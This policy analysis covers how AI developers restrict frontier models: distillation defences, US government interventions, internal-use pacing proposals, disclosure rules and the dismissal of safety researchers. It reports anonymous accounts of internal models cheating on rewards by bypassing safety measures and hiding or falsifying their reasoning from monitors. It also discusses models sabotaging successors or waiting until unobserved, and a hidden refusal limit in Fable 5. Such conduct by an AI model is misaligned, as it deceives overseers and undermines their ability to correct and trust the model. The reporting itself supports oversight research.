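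Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. The campaigns were about 6,400 times as large as a benchmark run of 500 tasks with five attempts at each, which produces 2,500 answers.

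This exaggerates the difference for multi-step benchmarks, since each attempt may involve dozens of exchanges. But even at 50 exchanges per attempt, the benchmark would need only 125,000, less than 1% of Anthropic's total.

Limiting the number of queries can make a model much harder to copy while still letting rivals measure its performance. If a developer won't allow even a few hundred test questions, fear of distillation is a poor explanation for the restriction.

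OpenAI's defense against distillation also leaves outsiders largely able to measure its models. It sells the models to the public but shows users only a summary of their reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Benchmarks usually mark only the final answer, so a tester can still score the model without seeing its reasoning.

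On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published a fuller account of its defences, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It included an experiment on how much the hidden reasoning helps a copier. OpenAI had a model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's strength work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Next, it trained two copies of another model, one on summaries of the first model's reasoning and the other on the full text. It then gave both copies some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

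The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives these scores on two cybersecurity tests, with the largest allowance for reasoning:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
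| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The copy trained on full reasoning beat the copy trained on summaries in all four comparisons, but not when OpenAI gave the models few tokens to reason with. With about 16,000 tokens instead of 520,000, the copy trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, 18.0% to 13.6%. A model that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. The experiment is decent evidence that hiding reasoning slows a copier down. But OpenAI used only one student model and plans to try others, so the results don't show how much hiding reasoning would slow a well-funded competitor.

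OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and uses classifiers to catch these requests and any reasoning that leaks into answers. In its own tests with automated attackers, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) adds that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

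These defences can still distort a measurement by accident. GPT-6.2 discards some of its reasoning if a developer changes earlier parts of a conversation, for example by replacing them with a summary. It then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can lower the quality of its answers. A tester whose harness shortens conversations this way could underrate the model. OpenAI's tool for condensing conversations avoids the problem, so a tester should try it before concluding that GPT-6.2 is slow or expensive.

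OpenAI's revised usage policy, which took effect on the same day, bars customers from using its models to create training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. 日本時事新聞 describes the policy as aimed at copying, so it seems unlikely to affect a company that only wants to compare scores. It is more likely to affect one that uses an OpenAI model to grade its own model's answers during training.

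Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation is both a commercial and a safety problem, because it lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and the copies lack the original's safeguards. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* replies that distillation is standard industry practice. Nvidia, for example, built its latest Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese open-weight models. A developer that restricts access for fear of distillation may therefore be protecting itself against ordinary competition as well as against unsafe copies.

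It is hard to tell whether distillation influenced the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic blocked distillation requests in Fable 5 from the first day, but its hacking filters arrived on the same day, so the timing fits both motives. The list of partners is some evidence against a distillation motive, because Google and Microsoft build competing models and helped deliver this one through their clouds. But Anthropic may have trusted them to honour a contract while worrying about companies it could not sue. If OpenAI's technical defences were still letting through half of some attacks in September, Anthropic also had reason to doubt its own in April. Distillation was probably a supporting reason, but Anthropic gave hacking as the main one, and nothing it did by June contradicts that.

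### When the government steps in

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of both companies' newest models. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before any other trusted partner gets access. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

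On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to avoid the difficulties of applying the order selectively.

The government cited national security, and the dispute centred on a jailbreak that it thought adversaries could exploit. Anthropic replied that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive, and that the capability shown in the report was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The blogger Manton Reece quoted this reply and thought Anthropic seemed too annoyed for the suspension to be marketing (Reece, 2026). Reece also observed that a company telling everyone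 its model is dangerous affects how people see the model, whether or not the danger is significant.

Mythos 5 returned first, with limited access, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress. This Week in Startups' *Guess who's back, back, back again* reports that the government then let Anthropic restore Fable 5 to a much wider public, while Mythos 5 remained limited to select customers with White House approval.

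The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes the argument that followed. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States was departing from its own strategy for the AI race. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that AI had advanced quickly because the labs kept overtaking one another. Others, including some investors, accepted a role for government but wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

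The directive to Anthropic was easy to recognise as a government restriction. It limited access by nationality, which a commercial motive would hardly explain, and excluded even some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic objected publicly and restored access only when the government agreed. The government's role was harder to recognise with GPT-5.6. Without reports of the White House's request, outsiders would have seen an ordinary staged release and might have attributed it to caution, a shortage of computing capacity or marketing.

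Officials can privately ask a developer to restrict a model, so an outsider can rarely rule out such a request. Anthropic had briefed government agencies about Mythos Preview by April, but there is no public sign that they asked it to restrict the model.

The interventions also changed how a rival should read a developer's claims. A developer normally wants its models to look strong, but if it expects the government to restrict the strongest models, it has a reason to make its own look weaker. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that labs might try to "game" any benchmarks regulators relied on.

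Anthropic's emphasis changed within about two months. In April it stressed how far Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models, and in June it stressed that other companies' models could do what the government was worried about. The statements are compatible, because the June one concerned a single report about a jailbreak. But a rival that discounts what developers tell investors should also discount what they tell a government deciding whether to let them sell a model.

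### Keeping a model from competitors

AI researchers expect competition to become an important reason for withholding models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and asked them whether companies would release models that could do a meaningful share of AI research.

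Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. Those expecting secrecy gave three main reasons:

| Reason for keeping the model internal | Transcripts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Security, or preventing the spread of capabilities | 6 |

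One argument is that a company short of computing power should use it where it is most valuable. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, in which case selling that capacity to customers would be a waste. Another thought that a company could keep its largest model to itself and sell smaller ones distilled from it, earning revenue without exposing the original to copying.

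Participants also saw pressures against restricting access. In seven transcripts, they said governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. In June 2026 the US government did nearly the opposite and cut off outside users. In three transcripts, participants said companies could not protect their lead for long anyway, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other labs make the same discoveries.

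The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven agreed. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, and only seven worked at a frontier company at the time. One author devised the categories without a second person to check them, and an AI model sorted participants by whether they expected internal or public release. The counts show how many people raised a reason, not how much weight they gave it. All 25 spoke before Mythos Preview existed. The study is useful for finding plausible motives, but it cannot establish how often companies act on them.

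When the participants cited "competitive advantage", they mostly meant that a released model would speed up a rival's work, which is different from letting the rival find out how good the model is. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in June for limiting Fable 5's help with building language models. The limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", according to a system card passage quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. This seems to be the closest either Anthropic or OpenAI has come to giving rivals' knowledge or progress as a reason for a restriction, and it concerns using the model, not testing it.

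No developer appears to have publicly said that it restricted a model to prevent benchmarking. This silence is only weak evidence that none had that motive, because admitting it would make customers wonder what the developer feared a comparison would show.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence of its motive. It published the model's scores in the system card, though it could easily have left them out if it had wanted to keep rivals from learning the model's strength. It also gave access to the AI Security Institute and to several companies that build their own AI models. Restricting use to cybersecurity probably did prevent those companies from running a full set of benchmarks, but a shortage of computing capacity explains that restriction at least as well as a wish to hide the model's strength.

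A small request would be a better test of the motive. Suppose a rival asks for a few hundred answers to harmless questions, under a contract that forbids training on them. Granting this would take very little computing power and wouldn't help hackers, and few models could be copied from so few answers. Anthropic promised OpenAI this kind of access in August 2025. If a developer refused while selling the same model to everyone else, few explanations would remain other than not wanting the rival to know how well the model scores.

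## Keeping regulators, researchers and the public informed when rivals are kept out

A developer that keeps a model from its rivals usually keeps it from almost everyone else. Safety researchers need access to one of the strongest models to study whether such models deceive people, because a weaker public model may behave differently. Officials have to write rules for models they have never seen. The public finds out what a model can do only after its developer has used it for weeks or months.

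By then the model may already have done some harm. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model doing AI research inside a company could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data if it had picked up bad goals or an attacker had tampered with it. They also give examples of outsiders finding problems once a developer gave them access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

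METR's chart of Anthropic's internal and public models gives an idea of how far behind the public is. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, calculated the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026 and found that it averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic's points are the same size as Epoch AI's, then when the public model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, the internal one scores about 74%. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, relays an estimate that the public is about 1.7 months behind. That delay matters little to an academic whose study takes a year, but it matters a great deal to a government that might want to act before the model helps to build the next one.

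### Doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Some people who know the unreleased models think the public should not get them at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described to Mills models far more powerful than anything on sale, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

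Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, because more capable models are better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

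Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

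Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many held each view. The story is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute, but not of what most staff think. Anthropic's reply also weakens the argument that internal use is a safe compromise, because a model that its developer cannot control is dangerous wherever it runs.

Within a week, Anthropic had confirmed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

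### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei explained the pause on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that also outlines a possible American law on frontier AI. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and to govern the pace of frontier development.

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei sees it as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, but no model can yet build its successor without human help. To separate routine use from full self-improvement, Amodei suggests that developers should not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models during its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend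 this period.

Anthropic's own commitment is much shorter. As an experiment, it will keep each model that advances the frontier out of such research for 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that self-improvement might reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

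In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Anthropic has also put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland expects that to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a rule about how a company uses its models can matter more than a much longer delay to one training run.

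Outsiders learn nothing from a waiting period alone. A developer could finish a model, wait two weeks and use it to develop its successor without announcing any of this. Amodei relies on the evaluators to address this problem. They would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a company's safeguards were adequate and worked as the company described.

Anthropic agreed to such an assessment by METR in October. In November METR published its finding, which rivals could also read, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI in June, so a competitor reassured by that statement had reason to reconsider. An evaluator inside the company can therefore give rivals stronger evidence of the company's capabilities than its own announcements do, because rivals have more reason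 to believe the evaluator.

### Patel's amendment

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to have the model while the developer waits. Under Patel's proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier. In June, Jeremy Howard went further, suggesting that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard was arguing that a company that wanted to slow self-improvement should start with itself, though he did not want to slow it himself.

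Patel would give developers time to build safeguards before release, and would even let a public model refuse to do frontier AI research. For example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own research as long as it also sold Fable, the filtered version, to the public.

The history of Claude Mythos Preview makes the rules easier to compare. Times in the table run from the model's first internal release on 24 February, because the date its training ended is not public. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, counts as the public version, and the comparison leaves out the government's suspension of it.

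| Rule | Earliest use in AI research | Outsiders who could have tested it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March | None publicly known |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May | Project Glasswing partners and the AI Security Institute |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | 7 September | Any paying customer |

The last date probably exaggerates the delay. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to finish its filters sooner.

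Patel's main argument is that a model too risky to release to the public is also too risky to use for AI research inside the company that built it. If the company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they probably cannot catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data either.

Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow unless a rule prevents it. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, satisfy its lawyers and train the model for jobs such as designing slides. None of this work advances AI research. The public may also turn against new models as they replace more workers. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

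*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes figures that Patel takes from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use had risen to about a third of all Claude use, from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. A leaked investor letter is not a reliable source for exact figures, but such a rapid rise would be consistent with Patel's prediction.

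The rule would also restore direct benchmarking. Competitors could test every leading model for three months before its developer used it to help build the next one, and Patel hopes this would make the race less intense. Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model gives this hope some support, because its firms can pace themselves more easily when they see each other's progress.

### Misuse, copying and help to rivals

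Some of the problems a company must solve before a public release also have to be solved before it uses the model for AI research. Patel thinks this is true of all of them, but some arise only with public release. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of requests for help with a weapon. If members of the public make 10,000 such requests, ten get through. A few thousand employees may make none, so the same filter could be adequate inside the company despite being too weak for a public release.

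A public release without incident would not prove that a model was fit for AI research either. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay very convincing but was less convinced on this point. A model that helps customers with spreadsheets has no opportunity to sabotage its successor, and a model that can tell when people are monitoring it might wait until they aren't.

Patel's argument applies to a company that withholds a model because it cannot control it, since that company has no good excuse for letting the model build the next one. If a company worries only about malicious strangers, it can consistently keep using the model internally, and the argument does not apply. Mills's sources were mostly worried about control, so Patel's argument applies to them.

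A public release also lets competitors copy the model. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) relays a CNBC report that large technology companies and national security experts were calling for action against Chinese companies that distil American models. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he would do nothing, and suggested that Americans could distil models too. Patel's rule would give copiers three months to collect outputs while the developer could not use the model for its own research. Hiding the model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts would slow copiers down, but determined ones can collect a lot of output, as Anthropic found when it counted 16 million exchanges.

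Rivals could also use a released model as a research assistant. In a post that doesn't refer to Patel's proposal, Whitfill imagines OpenAI using each GPT model to build the next until it reaches GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks whether anyone has explained how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically.

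Patel answers that public models could refuse such work. Anthropic tried to limit it in Fable 5 and had to apologise for hiding the limit. Even a visible limit would hinder independent safety researchers who train their own models, and they are among the people a public release should help. It would also be hard to decide what to refuse, because much AI research is ordinary software engineering, and a model that refused all of that would be of little use to customers.

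The objection that access helps rivals therefore seems the hardest to answer. Developers can improve their defences against misuse and copying, but a model that is more useful for general engineering also helps competitors more. Patel wants the rule to cover the whole industry. If carefully worded, it would stop American companies from using one another's newest models in this way, but it would not stop foreign companies.

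David Sacks makes a similar point about China in criticising mandatory testing. He warned that models would have to wait for approval and that the United States would handicap itself, because China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair answer to the worry about competition at home, but it doesn't address the worry about China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with restaurants abroad. Sacks also called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", which is closer to Patel's position than to keeping the best models inside a few companies.

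### What to report about an internal model

A developer that won't release a model can still describe it, and can tell a regulator more than it tells the public. In Ding's economic model, the benefit of such confidential reports is that they make leading developers less afraid of provoking their rivals. Charnock and colleagues sort the information these reports might contain into four categories.

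| Category | Examples | What publication could reveal | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to public models, share of computing used by internal models | A new training run, research strategy, a shift of resources towards AI research | Publish after a delay or as a summary, and give sensitive figures to regulators or under a non-disclosure agreement |
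| Usage | Tasks, hours of work without human steering, share of changes to training systems that experts review | Private working methods and new uses for AI | Publish general descriptions and show the details to trusted evaluators |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Weak points that a thief, an attacker or the model itself could exploit | Publish training principles, but send details of safeguards through secure channels |
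| Governance | Forbidden uses, staff with access, procedures for reporting incidents | Embarrassing gaps in the company's procedures | Publish a summary and agree to a confidential review |

Competitors would gain most from the first two categories. Safety and governance information would mostly help attackers or embarrass the company, so a developer that cites competition to justify withholding all four categories overstates the competitive risk.

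A short delay works well for facts that soon lose their value. A developer could tell a regulator at once that it had derived an internal model from a certain public one, and tell everyone else a few weeks later. But if internal models are only about seven weeks ahead of public ones, the public would hear about most models just as they went on sale.

Summaries hide a developer's methods better than they hide its progress. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, which doesn't show competitors how to match the model but gives them good reason to hurry. Expressing computing use as a percentage has the same limitation. A rival that learned that internal models' share had tripled would be about as alarmed as if it also knew the number of chips. Charnock and colleagues recommend private reports or non-disclosure agreements for figures that might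 intensify the race.

Technical data published for safety reasons can also be used to judge which company is ahead. OpenAI has proposed pacing AI development by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first, largest stage of training. In early December Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve to help governments and companies agree on a safe pace, with a warning that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. According to Wissner-Gross, outsiders used the curve to rank companies within hours. One put Anthropic about two months ahead of OpenAI. Another noticed that an internal Claude scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

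An evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement can see confidential details but publish only its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR report on the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let METR examine their strongest internal models. METR may therefore know more about how the four companies compare than any of them does. This arrangement informs the public only if the evaluator is free to publish unwelcome conclusions, so the agreement should protect technical details without shielding the company's reputation.

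For companies that find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues choose four disclosures to make first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors its models for, and how it plans to respond
- broadly how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures apply to its internal models
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

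They think these answers would bring large benefits at little risk to the company. That seems right for three of them, but a rival would most like to know how internal models differ from public ones. Their example of such a difference is a sudden advance in hacking ability, which was the main news in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. A developer worried about rivals should give that answer to a regulator first.

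Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to system cards, which usually leave out models that never go on sale. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. The second condition is necessary because a company could start using a model internally and put it on sale seven weeks later, all between two quarterly reports. But if a company published an unscheduled report, its rivals would know from the timing alone that something important had happened. It would be safer to send unscheduled reports to the regulator and publish the public version on fixed dates.

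Publishing reports on a schedule does not ensure that they are accurate. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access may be unable to check them, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This is too optimistic about a company that is selling shares or trying to avoid a government restriction. They argue more persuasively that a company required to publish bad findings may stop looking for them. Confidential reviews reduce that temptation.

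### What the law requires

California and New York have passed laws that cover a developer's internal use of its models. In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |
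| Confidential information on internal use | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Quarterly summary of risks | Model report to the EU's AI Office, including how the developer uses the model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Public information on safety | Safety framework that covers internal use | Safety framework that covers internal use | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |

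These rules give officials more information than they give the public. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. A model kept inside the company needs no such report, however capable it is. Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal models developers should disclose, so a regulator might be unable to compare two companies that both comply.

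SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The EU Code similarly lets developers leave sensitive commercial information out of their public summaries. A test score can be both commercially sensitive and important for safety, and the developer makes the first decision about whether to publish it. Anthropic's redacted risk report of August 2026 is an example of partial disclosure, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites it among the company's efforts to inform the public.

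The most powerful models may also fall outside the rules. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Wissner-Gross, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, and Anthropic therefore wants rules to start at 10²⁵. If Anthropic counts operations the way California does, SB 53's duties for individual frontier models would not apply to those models. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the law covered it.

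Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that Congress was considering in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, its original version would have written the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law, including reports on internal use and permission to redact. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, ensuring that officials learned of it before customers and most competitors did.

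A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would change the flow of information most, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would not have to wait for a quarterly summary to learn about a new internal model. The draft would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If internal models stay about seven weeks ahead of public ones, that delay is around ten times as long as their lead.

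Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lawsuits would also inform the public, since a court can order a company to hand over documents it would never have published. But they usually come after the harm, so they cannot replace reports.

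### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

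The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not show what the researchers told METR or which rules they broke, if any. OpenAI may have had a legitimate objection to how the researchers shared information, even if the information concerned safety and METR was entitled to some of it. A company that shows an evaluator its unreleased models has good reason to control who sends which files. But the dismissals could still lead other employees to decide that it is safest to tell evaluators nothing.

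California's SB 53 would give such employees only partial protection. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A developer that invites evaluators in should therefore put in writing what its staff may tell them and which documents need approval first, because employees may otherwise learn the limits only when the company fires someone for crossing them. It should also let the evaluators report any attempt to stop staff from talking.
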